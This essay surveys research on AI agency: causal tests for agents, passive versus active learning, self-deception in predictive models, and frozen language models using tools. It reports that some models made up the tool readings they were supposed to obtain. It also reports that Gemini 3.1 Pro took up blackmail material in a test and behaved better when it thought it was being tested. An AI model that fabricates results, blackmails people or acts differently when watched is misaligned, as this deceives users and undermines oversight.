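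These arrows don't yet show that the mouse is after the cheese. The procedure also has to separate ends from means, and to check that the decision rule responds because of what the decision brings about. It therefore looks for terminal edges, which are arrows between mechanisms that pass two checks:

- The decision rule still responds to a change in the mechanism of the supposed goal after the experimenter has cut the goal off from everything it affects. If so, the goal matters for its own sake.
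- The decision rule stops responding after the experimenter has cut the decision off from everything it affects. If so, the rule was responding because of the decision's effects.

The arrow from the cheese is a terminal edge. The mouse's utility affects nothing else in the model, so there are no effects to cut. If the mouse's choice had no effect on its position, the mouse would have no reason to go a different way when the cheese moved. The arrow from the ice is not a terminal edge, because the mouse's position matters only as a means of getting cheese. If the position made no difference to the chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was.

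A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge points out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. A graph with no terminal edges contains no agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions. Agents must choose the best available policy after every combination of interventions, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. Experimenters must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. Only decisions may have mechanisms with terminal edges pointing into them. An agent's decisions must affect its own utilities, and each agent's group of decisions and utilities must be separate from every other agent's. Neural networks rarely find the best policy for complicated tasks, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. Under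 weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

The algorithm makes mistakes when the assumption about separate groups fails. If a robot and the person it helps share a utility, the algorithm treats them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose policy benefits it only through other people's reactions to that policy. For example, suppose a farmer grows clover next door to a beekeeper, who knows the farmer's habits but places the hives before seeing this year's clover. The habit of planting clover brings bees to the farmer's orchard, but no single planting does, so the algorithm would label the planting as chance. This could matter for AI, since a model's general tendencies may affect how its developers train it even if no single output does.

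### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat reacts to temperature much as the mouse with the fixed instinct reacts to smell. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this test. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

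They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Once the weights are frozen, a policy will not change if its actions start to have different effects, but training it again in the altered environment would produce a different policy. So they count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the policy. The words "in general" leave room for a frozen network that adapts to new information within a prompt. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

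*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) adds a condition that clarifies the case against frozen policies. It starts with a looser definition, in which something is an agent relative to a utility if it always responds in the best way for that utility. By this definition, the rock in the pipe is an agent relative to a constant utility, because nothing it could do would be better. Describing the rock this way leads to no false predictions, but also to no useful ones. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A frozen policy, like the rock, fails this condition because its rule is the same under every setting.

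*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the causal test but also requires that a system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. A thermostat's designers can obviously do this, but it is much less clear that a training procedure can.

### The same test on fixed data

We can extend Kenton and colleagues' test to the toy network that chooses between "barks" and "sings", though they do not apply it to a network learning next-word prediction from fixed text. Suppose a machine shuts the gate to a field of sheep when the network emits "barks" and opens it when the network emits "sings". Then somebody rewires the machine so that the words have the opposite effects.

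If the network learns from fixed text, the first step still takes w from 0 to 0.5, because the next word in the text is "barks". The network becomes more likely to emit "barks", and the sheep get out. If the network learns by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 whenever the gate shuts, the rewiring reverses its training. Emitting "barks" now earns nothing, while emitting "sings" earns the reward and lowers w from 0 to −0.5.

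The results differ because only one of these learners receives data about what its outputs did. Kenton and colleagues trace the route this data takes in a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a payout. The payout rule determines the first round's payout, which the algorithm uses to set its policy for the second round. In a causal diagram that omits the intermediate steps, an arrow runs from the payout rule to the policy. This route does not exist when a model is trained on fixed text.

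The training process adapts to changes in the loss. If engineers replaced the loss with −ln of the probability given to "sings", the first step would take w to −0.5. If they made the loss constant, every gradient would be zero and w would not move. The arrow from the loss therefore passes both checks for a terminal edge, so the algorithm should label the prediction as a decision and a low loss as its goal. By this test, training on fixed data is an agent, but a very narrow one. It adapts to the text, as the mouse adapts to the ice, because the text affects the loss, but it does not adapt to the gate.

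Kenton and colleagues classify a system as an agent even though all it does is reduce its prediction error. They analyse actor-critic learning, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the predicted one. Their algorithm labels the critic as an agent separate from the actor. Unlike the next-word predictor, the critic learns from rewards that arrive after the actor has acted, so its predictions change if actions start to have different effects.

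The paper also discusses reinforcement learning in which a human may override the system's actions before they take effect. The best policy then generally depends on when the human steps in. In next-word training, by contrast, an engineer could replace every word the network outputs without affecting the weights.

A recommender system is a harder case. It chooses content to maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts, and companies often build this model from past data. Even so, Kenton and colleagues find a causal path from the way recommendations change people's opinions to the recommender's policy. If people had reacted differently, the past data would have been different, and so would the predicted clicks and the policy. Fixed data can therefore carry information about consequences, as long as the change in the world came before the data was collected.

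The same is true of text. If insults made people generous, charities would write different letters, and a network trained on those letters would make different predictions. But those predictions would be the same even if nobody ever saw them, because people's reactions affect them only through the text. The recommender, by contrast, chooses articles for their predicted effect on clicks, so it would have no basis for choosing one over another if its choice didn't change the predicted clicks.

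A shepherd who hadn't heard about the rewiring would also say "barks", so a defender of the network could say that the test is unfair, since the training process receives no information about the gate. But if we tell the shepherd, he or she will say "sings" to keep the sheep in. We can get this information into training only by changing the data or the loss. If we add a sentence to the text explaining that "barks" now opens the gate, training will make the network better at predicting that sentence, but the loss will still favour "barks" after "the dog". If we change the loss to penalise "barks", the network will change, but only because we adapted the loss to the rewiring.

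A network and its engineers together form a broader agent, just as a thermostat and its designers do. Engineers who found sheep on the road would choose different text for the next network. A lineage of networks could adapt in this way to its effects on the world, even if each network learned from fixed data.

### What the word "agent" assumes

Turner compares calling a trained policy an agent to a detective calling a suspect "the criminal". Turner would call a policy agentic only after learning that it works by planning towards a goal it represents, for example by searching three steps ahead for the action that leads to the most diamonds. The useful question is then which kinds of training tend to produce such planning in a given network. Turner sees no obvious reason why the weight updates of reinforcement learning would produce it and those of next-word prediction would not, and warns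 that a model trained only on fixed text could still seek power.

A reader made a related complaint about Kenton and colleagues' paper, suggesting that they use a word such as "consequentialist" instead of "agent" because everybody already has a favourite theory of what an agent is.

Turner's standard and the causal test can give opposite answers. A frozen chess program that searches through possible moves meets Turner's standard because it plans towards a goal. It fails the causal test because, if somebody changed how knights move without updating the rules its search uses, it would keep planning for the old game.

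Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a group working on the theory of AI alignment, reviewed the essay that favours the training procedure over the policy. Kosoy thinks the essay has a valid point but takes it too far and barely discusses what an agent is. One definition in the review is that an agent effectively pursues a goal in an unknown environment, so it must do well in a wide variety of environments. The mouse example shows why a frozen policy may not qualify. A policy of always going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time where the cheese is usually on the right, but only 30 per cent where it is usually on the left. A process that trains a new policy in each place gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time in both.

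Under Kosoy's other definition, which concerns how a system works, an agent learns a model of its environment, uses it to plan how to reach a goal, and carries out the plan. A reinforcement-learning algorithm arguably does all of this if we treat the policy as its plan. Kosoy considers the case stronger when the system keeps learning during use and weaker, though not hopeless, when training ends before deployment. Even a system that keeps learning can fail if its algorithm copes badly with unfamiliar conditions. Neither definition mentions who produced the data, but a learner that sees the results of its own actions has an advantage in an environment that nobody has described to it.

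Comments on Turner's essay suggest another reason reinforcement learning might produce agents. A prediction loss grades every word, so any internal goal that pulls the network away from the recorded text raises the loss immediately. Reinforcement learning often gives a single score for a long series of actions, which leaves the network freer to find its own way to the result. It may have to learn intermediate aims, such as finding a key before trying a locked door. If this is right, how closely training constrains each output matters more than who produced the data.

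Another commenter points to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Its objective has the same optimum as a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the commenter expects it to affect agency similarly. This is some evidence, but real training runs stop well short of the optimum, and the two methods could have produced quite different networks by then. Someone also points out in reply that developers can run the method in rounds, with new answers from the model each time, which makes it much more like reinforcement learning.

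### Choosing a frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables a researcher includes. In their example, the variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the researcher leaves out the blueprint, but it becomes the utility if the researcher leaves out the readings' correctness instead, as if the designer wanted the thermometer for its own sake.

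Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this sort. They take four properties from earlier work in philosophy and biology: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system has each property requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. If a person is feeling their way with a stick, we could draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables, a point for which they cite Kenton and colleagues. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

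Their point about adaptation bears most directly on the causal test. A fixed policy that gives different actions in different situations is adaptive if adapting means changing its output, but not if it means changing the policy itself. The mouse that always walks towards the smell of cheese is adaptive by the first standard but not the second. The causal test uses the second, stricter standard, and its result for frozen policies depends heavily on that choice.

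*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes classifying how systems process information and reserving agency for the highest of three classes of processing. But something can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking towards the front of a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track, and both speeds are objective.

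Physics has a rule for converting a speed measured in one frame into the speed measured in another. The frame-dependent view of agency has no such rule yet, because Abel and colleagues have not defined their frames mathematically. Two researchers who reach different verdicts may therefore not know whether they disagree about the system or have only described it differently.

Jørgensen and colleagues supply part of such a rule. In actor-critic learning, neither the actor nor the critic maximises the actual reward, yet the whole system seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues had suggested, without showing why, that a simpler model with one reward-seeking agent was also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the simpler model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, meaning it preserves the causal relationships between the parts. Researchers can therefore call a group of components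 an agent only if that description fits what the components do.

If Abel and colleagues are right, we cannot use the causal test to decide whether a network is an agent independently of any frame, but we can use it to compare two networks within the same frame. If the frame includes the toy network, its update rule and the gate, but not the engineers, the network in reinforcement learning adapts when somebody rewires the gate, while the one learning from fixed text does not. If the frame also includes the engineers, both systems can adapt, but the network learning from fixed text will keep letting the sheep out until somebody notices and changes the text.

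## Learners trained on data another agent collected

The network that learned from fixed text could not adapt to the rewired gate because nothing in its data recorded what the gate did. Some fixed data, such as the logs of a person driving a car, do record actions and their results in full, although the learner did not choose the actions. Pezzulo and colleagues argued that a passive learner misses something that an active one gains. To test this, an experimenter has to give two learners the same information but let only one of them choose the actions.

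### The tandem experiment

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one steered. Only the kitten that steered developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney built a similar arrangement for neural networks that play Atari video games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Their networks estimate a value for each possible action, roughly the further score a player can expect after taking it. The active network usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally takes a random one. Training adjusts its estimates using batches from a store of its last million steps. The passive network has the same design and learning rule and receives the same batches in the same order, but it starts from different random weights, and none of its actions enter the data. After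 every million steps, the researchers let each network play alone and recorded its score.

The passive networks generally failed to learn adequately from data that were enough for the active networks. The gap appeared across 57 Atari games, and again with a different type of network and on simpler control tasks. After 100 million steps, the active and passive networks gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75 per cent of states, on average. Their values tended to be similar for the actions the active network usually took, and differed more for the others.

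Ostrovski and colleagues think that these neglected actions are the main cause. In Breakout, for example, the player slides a bat to return a ball. Suppose the active network nearly always moves right when the ball falls to the right, so the data contain very few moves to the left. A neural network fills such gaps by generalising from other situations, and it may overestimate the value of moving left. If the active network makes this error, it moves left, misses the ball, and soon has data showing that the move was bad, whereas the passive network never gets data that would correct the same error.

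The researchers tested this explanation against others. Networks of this type learn partly from their own estimates of later values, so their errors could compound. But when the passive network learned from targets based on the active network's estimates, its values were no longer inflated, and it still failed at all but the easiest games. Extra training on the same batches made it perform worse. It performed better relative to the active network when the active network took more random actions, which put more of the neglected actions into the data. It also came much closer to the active network's performance, and matched it in some games, when it learned to copy the active network's values for every action, including those the active network had not taken.

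In a second version of the experiment, they trained one network in the usual way and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on data from that play. The copy began as a skilled player, and its data came from exactly the policy it started with, yet its play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. Its play also collapsed when it learned only to predict the scores that followed the recorded actions, even though its predictions on those data improved. Data that match a policy at the start of training soon stop matching it, because each update changes the policy and the data do not include the new policy's mistakes.

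The gap shrank substantially when the passive network also played and 10 to 20 per cent of its training data came from its own games. At 50 per cent, the gap vanished. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data. That may be too strong, because they mention earlier work in which offline reinforcement learning did well at Atari games. That work used all 200 million steps of a training run, while their passive network had only the latest million at any time. However, giving their network more stored data slowed its decline but mostly did not prevent it.

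Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the experiment on 31 tasks, mostly with simulated robots. They used DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and then trains its policy on those predictions. The passive learners usually did worse, because their policies led them into situations that the data did not cover, where the predictions were poor. They did even worse when trained only on the later, more expert half of the active learner's experience. They did better with data from an agent rewarded for exploring, and on some tasks they matched an active learner that had practised the task itself. Passive learners also caught up when they were allowed to act whenever they strayed too far from familiar situations, which added only about 6 per cent to the data they already had.

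Choosing one's own data seems to help mainly because it exposes one's own errors. A passive learner could get the same benefit from somebody else's data if that person happened to explore the right places. Held and Hein's experiment might suggest the stronger conclusion that having caused the data matters in itself.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

The passive Atari networks had to work out how good each action was, including actions they rarely saw. An imitator has an easier job because it only needs to copy what a good player did. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied whether imitation could also teach a network how to run experiments in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

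The first task has five variables, A to E, with causal links that change from one episode to the next. The player first has enough turns to set each variable once and see how the others change. It is then told which variable to make as large as possible. An expert program experimented on every variable, worked out the links from the results, and chose the best action. The network learned to predict the expert's actions from recordings and took no actions of its own during training.

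The recordings never included a system in which D affected E, even indirectly. The researchers tested the network on systems where E depended most strongly on D. The network experimented, used the new link, and earned close to the maximum reward, whereas one that had only memorised which variables affect E would have left D alone. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than did those of any of four shortcuts, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

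A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. Even when those five had never appeared together in training, the network experimented on each of them once and left the others alone.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had learned only by predicting text. The task described objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these properties determined the reward, but the model wasn't told which. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, such as colour or shape. The model then had to experiment to discover that the answer was now the third property. It could do this only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

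These results weaken the argument that a learner must intervene during training to understand causes. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper are still experimental data when somebody else reads them. But their network did have to act after training, because it could not have identified a new system's causal links just by watching.

In these small experiments, the systems had few variables and no loops, the network had exactly the actions it needed, and the supply of expert recordings was unlimited. Chinchilla chose from a list of options, and the researchers gave it worked examples that had performed well on similar tasks. They expect active training to produce more robust strategies, and do not claim that passive learning is as good.

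In the task with five variables, the expert also had no private information. It started each episode without knowing the links between them and worked them out from results the network could see. Real experts often know things that the record of their actions leaves out, and an imitator can then make errors that more recordings will not fix.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with an example equivalent to five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which machine is best pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model learns from records of the expert's pulls and payouts, but the records don't include which machine was best. The model predicts the expert very well. If the expert pulls machine 3,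 the model correctly raises the probability that machine 3 is the best, because the expert knows which one is.

The model takes over and does whatever it predicts the expert would do. It has no information yet, so it picks a machine at random. Suppose it pulls machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so the model should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But it also treats its own pull as if the expert had made it. The expert is six times as likely to pull a machine if it is the best, so the pull multiplies the odds by six, and the pull and the loss together double them.

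If machine 3 keeps losing, the probability that it is the best changes as follows:

| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Model treats its pulls as the expert's | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

The more the model loses, the more it favours the machine. In symbols, where b is the best machine, a is the pull and o is the payout, the model calculates

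P(b | a, o) ∝ P(b) × P(a | b) × P(o | a, b)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The term P(a | b) is how likely the expert is to make that pull if b is the best machine. It belongs there when the expert acts, but not when the model does, because the model chose without knowing b. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's own action as an intervention, which they write as do(a), and drop the term:

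P(b | do(a), o) ∝ P(b) × P(o | a, b)

They simulated both methods for twenty rounds, with machine 1 as the best. In one run of the faulty method, the model pulled machine 3 nineteen times, although it paid out only five times. The model settled on machine 2 in another run and found machine 1 in the third. With the correct method, it was mostly pulling machine 1 by the end of each of the three runs.

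This error is called an auto-suggestive delusion. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. Someone asks a language model about a research paper, and the model can't identify the author, so it guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so when the model reads its own guess back, it treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and keeps repeating the mistake. A larger model trained on more of the same text would have the same problem, because its assumption that writers know the author would be correct for the people who wrote that text and would fail only when applied to its own guesses.

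If the prompt includes the paper's title page, the guess adds almost nothing to what the model can already see. The delusion does the most damage when the hidden fact is important and the model cannot check it.

Later training to follow instructions may help models recognise their own words. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that an instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B made more confident predictions when reading its own answers than when reading those of other models. The same was true of all five instruction-trained models compared, but the original Llama model showed almost no difference. A model's own style may simply be easier for it to predict, so this result does not show that the model stops treating its guesses as evidence.

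### Expecting to play badly

Douglas and colleagues describe a second error, which requires no hidden facts. A common way to turn a predictor into a player is to have it predict what someone who went on to win would do next. But that prediction depends on how well the people in the data played afterwards.

Their example is a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. A heart in the first round gives a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever comes next. Every other sequence loses.

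Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, because they need two more diamonds, while those who start with a heart win half the time. Two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will too, two-thirds of the time. But if the model starts with a diamond, it will play two more and win, as every winner who started that way did. A diamond is therefore its best opening, yet it usually starts with a heart because the players in its data usually failed to follow a diamond with two more. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

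### Why training on its own results helps

Both errors shrink when the model trains on what happened after its own actions. In the card game, the model at first wins 67 per cent of its games. It starts a third of them with a diamond and wins all of those, and it wins half of the rest. Half of its wins therefore started with a diamond. If it trains on all its wins, it will start with a diamond half the time and win 75 per cent of its games. Each round of this training doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, so it will do so two-thirds of the time after the second round and four-fifths after the third.

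Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best available strategy in any game with a limited number of rounds, situations and actions, as long as the original policy gives every action some chance. The condition matters because if none of the original players had ever played three diamonds, the learner would have no such games to learn from. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, as the toy network did when it hardly ever emitted "barks".

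In the slot machine example, a given machine pays out 55 per cent of the time when the expert pulls it, because the expert often has a good reason to pull it. When the model picks a machine at random, it pays out only 35 per cent of the time. A model trained only on the expert's records learns to predict the higher rate for its own pulls, and training on the results of those pulls corrects the prediction.

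Ortega and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which the model acts during training and an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done. Recordings cannot replace that expert, because if the recorded expert pulled machine 2 and the model pulls machine 3, the recording does not show what the expert would have done next. Training on the results of the model's own actions requires no such expert, but the results must be real. Ortega and colleagues warn that if developers simply add a model's text to its training data, training will only confirm its delusions. For example, the sentence naming Maxwell would become further evidence for Maxwell.

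Douglas and colleagues tested the first error with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches, ten with the same correct setting in every game and five with random ones. The experts in the training data knew the full code. A model trained on their games learned to expect the lock to open once it had moved the last switches, even though it was guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. A measure of its false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time. Nearly all the skill therefore came from the experts' games, and the model's own experience mainly corrected its expectations.

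They tested the second error with noughts and crosses, starting from a model trained on all 255,168 possible games. When asked to play like a winner and given the first move, it averaged 0.71 points a game against a random opponent, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of training on its own games, it averaged 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell after the first round but then rose above its starting level. This does not refute the theory, which guarantees a fall only in the long run, but the better play may have had causes other than a fall in incoherence.

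### Comparisons on language models in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have compared the two kinds of data in already capable language models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight model on maths, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but with reinforcement learning the model forgot much less of what it already knew. To find out why, they compared four methods on the science questions. Methods that used the model's own fresh answers caused less forgetting, and also learning from wrong answers made little difference.

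Researchers explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on fixed labels by using a small network that has to show whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. For an even digit, it may answer with any even digit. Fixed labels could require the answer "2" from a network that already tends to answer "4", forcing a change that the task does not need. Reinforcement learning accepts "4", so the network changes less and forgets less. But when the researchers worked out which fixed labels would require the least change, training on those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fixed answers from a language model that had already been through reinforcement learning also worked as well as reinforcement learning. Fresh data are therefore a convenient way to find suitable answers, but another model can then learn those answers from a fixed set.

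*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, in models with up to 8 billion weights. Training on answers collected once from the initial model did not prevent the forgetting, but refreshing the answers at the start of each pass through the data could reduce it substantially. The copied Atari network's data also went out of date, but that network lost the skill it was practising, whereas these models lost other skills.

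A model's own answers can be better training material than another model's. In *CroCo* (2026), a model that learned from preferences between its own answers improved in 10 of 14 settings. With answers from a different model, its gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often close to zero or slightly negative.

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) studies a student model that learns from a teacher model's guidance on answers the student wrote. It concludes that answers collected once, before training, often work better than new ones collected at every step. A model that keeps learning from its own output can reinforce its habits as well as correct its mistakes. When the student wrote new answers at every step, they filled up with words such as "wait" and "hmm" and became longer and more hesitant than the teacher's.

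*Large Language Model Post-Training* summarises the trade-off sensibly. Training on a model's own answers reveals failures that appear only after its own earlier steps, such as an error in the third line of a proof. It does not reliably introduce useful behaviour that the model never produces, so developers need data from elsewhere for that. All of these experiments began with models that had already learned most of what they knew from fixed text, so they measure only what a competent model gains from its own data.

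### Competence and agency

Passive training makes competent action harder to learn but does not prevent it. Competence does not settle whether the learner is an agent. A mouse that always walks towards the smell of cheese is competent until the ice under it changes, but it fails the causal test for agency because it does not adapt when its steps have different effects. A beginner who loses every game of chess can still be an agent, because they are trying to win.

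The network that learned by imitation to run experiments is a more interesting case. Its weights were fixed during the tests, but it chose different actions when its experiments revealed different causal links. Kenton and colleagues allowed that a frozen network that adapts in this way could count as an agent. But the researchers who tested this network told it which variable to maximise, and it had learned to follow such instructions by copying a program that always followed them.

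## A frozen language model given tools

Like the network that learned by imitation to run experiments, a frozen language model can act on what it finds out if developers connect it to a program that runs its commands and returns the results as text. Its outputs then affect its later inputs, even though it may never have influenced its training data.

### One run, step by step

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had language models stack simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks without knowing their heights. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. A run might go like this:

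1. The program sends the model the rules and the task.
2. The model writes some reasoning, followed by the command "measure a".
3. The program generates a reading, say 9.2 cm, and adds it to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text. Its weights are the same as before, but it now gives different probabilities to the next words, and it writes "measure b".
5. After more readings, the model writes "stack a on d". The program moves the blocks and reports the result.

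The loop closes at the fourth step, because the text contains "9.2 cm" only as a result of the model's earlier command. The new information is only in the context, the text the model processes at each step, so deleting that text removes it.

A model can also break the loop by making up the program's replies. Everitt and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering often did this. If a model makes up a reading of 9.2 cm, for example, it learns nothing about the block.

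### Inference without learning

In active inference, perception can continue after learning has stopped. A householder who stopped revising their estimate of how often the step is wet could still read the forecast and put the awning out. Similarly, a frozen language model's weights hold general knowledge, such as how noisy measurements behave, while its context contains information about block a.

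Measuring is an action whose only benefit is information. Suppose two blocks are 9 and 8.5 cm tall. If the model takes one reading of each, the shorter block will look taller about 34 per cent of the time. Averaging 16 readings of each reduces this to about 5 per cent. Active inference favours plans that reduce uncertainty, so it can explain why an agent would take the extra readings. A language model with fixed weights can be described in this way, but that doesn't show that it compares plans by their expected free energy.

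*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay from July 2026, tries to explain how a system that only predicts could have actions and goals. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the system holds it. For example, if I believe I am about to pick up a glass of water, I usually do. A goal is a belief that the system considers probable and whose truth depends on the system's actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it will happen whatever I do, and "I will freeze" is not one because I don't expect it.

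This definition of action works well for the block task. If the model predicts that the next words are "measure a", the software will probably select those words and run the command, so the prediction comes true. When a model learns from fixed text, its predictions don't affect what comes next. The same weights can therefore produce actions in the block task but not when predicting fixed text.

The definition of a goal is less convincing. Someone who drinks too much at a party may fully expect a hangover, and the hangover depends on their drinking, but it isn't their goal. The essay acknowledges a different gap, since future Olympic champions may at first think a medal is unlikely. It suggests that a long-term goal is a belief so firmly held that other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, change to fit it. It doesn't yet give a full mathematical model of this.

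The essay's main evidence is Google DeepMind's research on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often recognised that a test was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. In one test that offered material for blackmail, it wrote that this "perfectly fits the scenario". The essay infers that Gemini was continuing the most coherent story, since a system with stable preferences would behave similarly however it interpreted the test. Gemini did behave better when it took a test to be a trap, but a model with the stable goal of doing whatever its examiners expected would also show this pattern, so the evidence doesn't settle whether Gemini has goals.

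### Telling the model that its actions have new effects

A language model can be an exception to Kenton and colleagues' general conclusion that frozen policies are not agents. If a user asks it to keep the sheep in and explains in the prompt that answering "barks" now opens the gate, it can answer "sings" instead, without any change to its weights.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a related test. If a system changes its behaviour once somebody guarantees an outcome, it was acting to bring about that outcome. A user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

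In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It left out the hints if the user had already mentioned a banana, but still gave them if the user had mentioned an apple. When it was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation to monkeys first.

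These conversations suggest that a frozen model can choose its words for their effects. But a sentence added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also affect the model in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It seems more likely that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous than that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user, as a naive reading of the test would imply.

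In the causal test, the mouse can also find out about changes for itself, whereas the user told GPT-4 about the ambulance. A model with tools could do what the mouse does by trying "barks", reading that the gate had opened, and then trying "sings".

A policy trained by reinforcement learning will not necessarily pass. *The Reasons that Agents Act* also discusses CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a policy trained only on such levels, it still ran to the end, so collecting the coin had not been its aim. A second policy, also trained by reinforcement learning but with coins in many places, did respond to the coin's new position, so the variety of training made the difference.

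*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* rates language models fairly low for agency. It credits them with adapting to context, but ranks this below the adaptation of a robotic gripper that updates its own parameters. It also describes a language model's knowledge of outcomes as correlations between prompts and responses, with no model of what actions cause. This rating seems too low, because the frozen network in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments used causal links it had discovered by acting, and GPT-4 steered towards "monkey" as a means to "banana".

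### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea of explaining systems by their goals into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description. A device follows rules that map its inputs to outputs, and an agent tries to achieve something. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

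They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions used only the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it, as in "turn right at a wall". The agent descriptions assumed that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and that it sometimes made mistakes. The table gives the surprise of each path, in nats, under both descriptions. The description with the lower figure explains the path better.

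| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the agent description is more than 900 times as likely as the device description, a gap of about 6.9 nats. The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed still counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by following simple rules.

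The test doesn't require the system to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well just by reacting to the board. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of weights, while the description "it wants to win" is very short. A frozen language model that stacked blocks well could count as an agent for the same reason.

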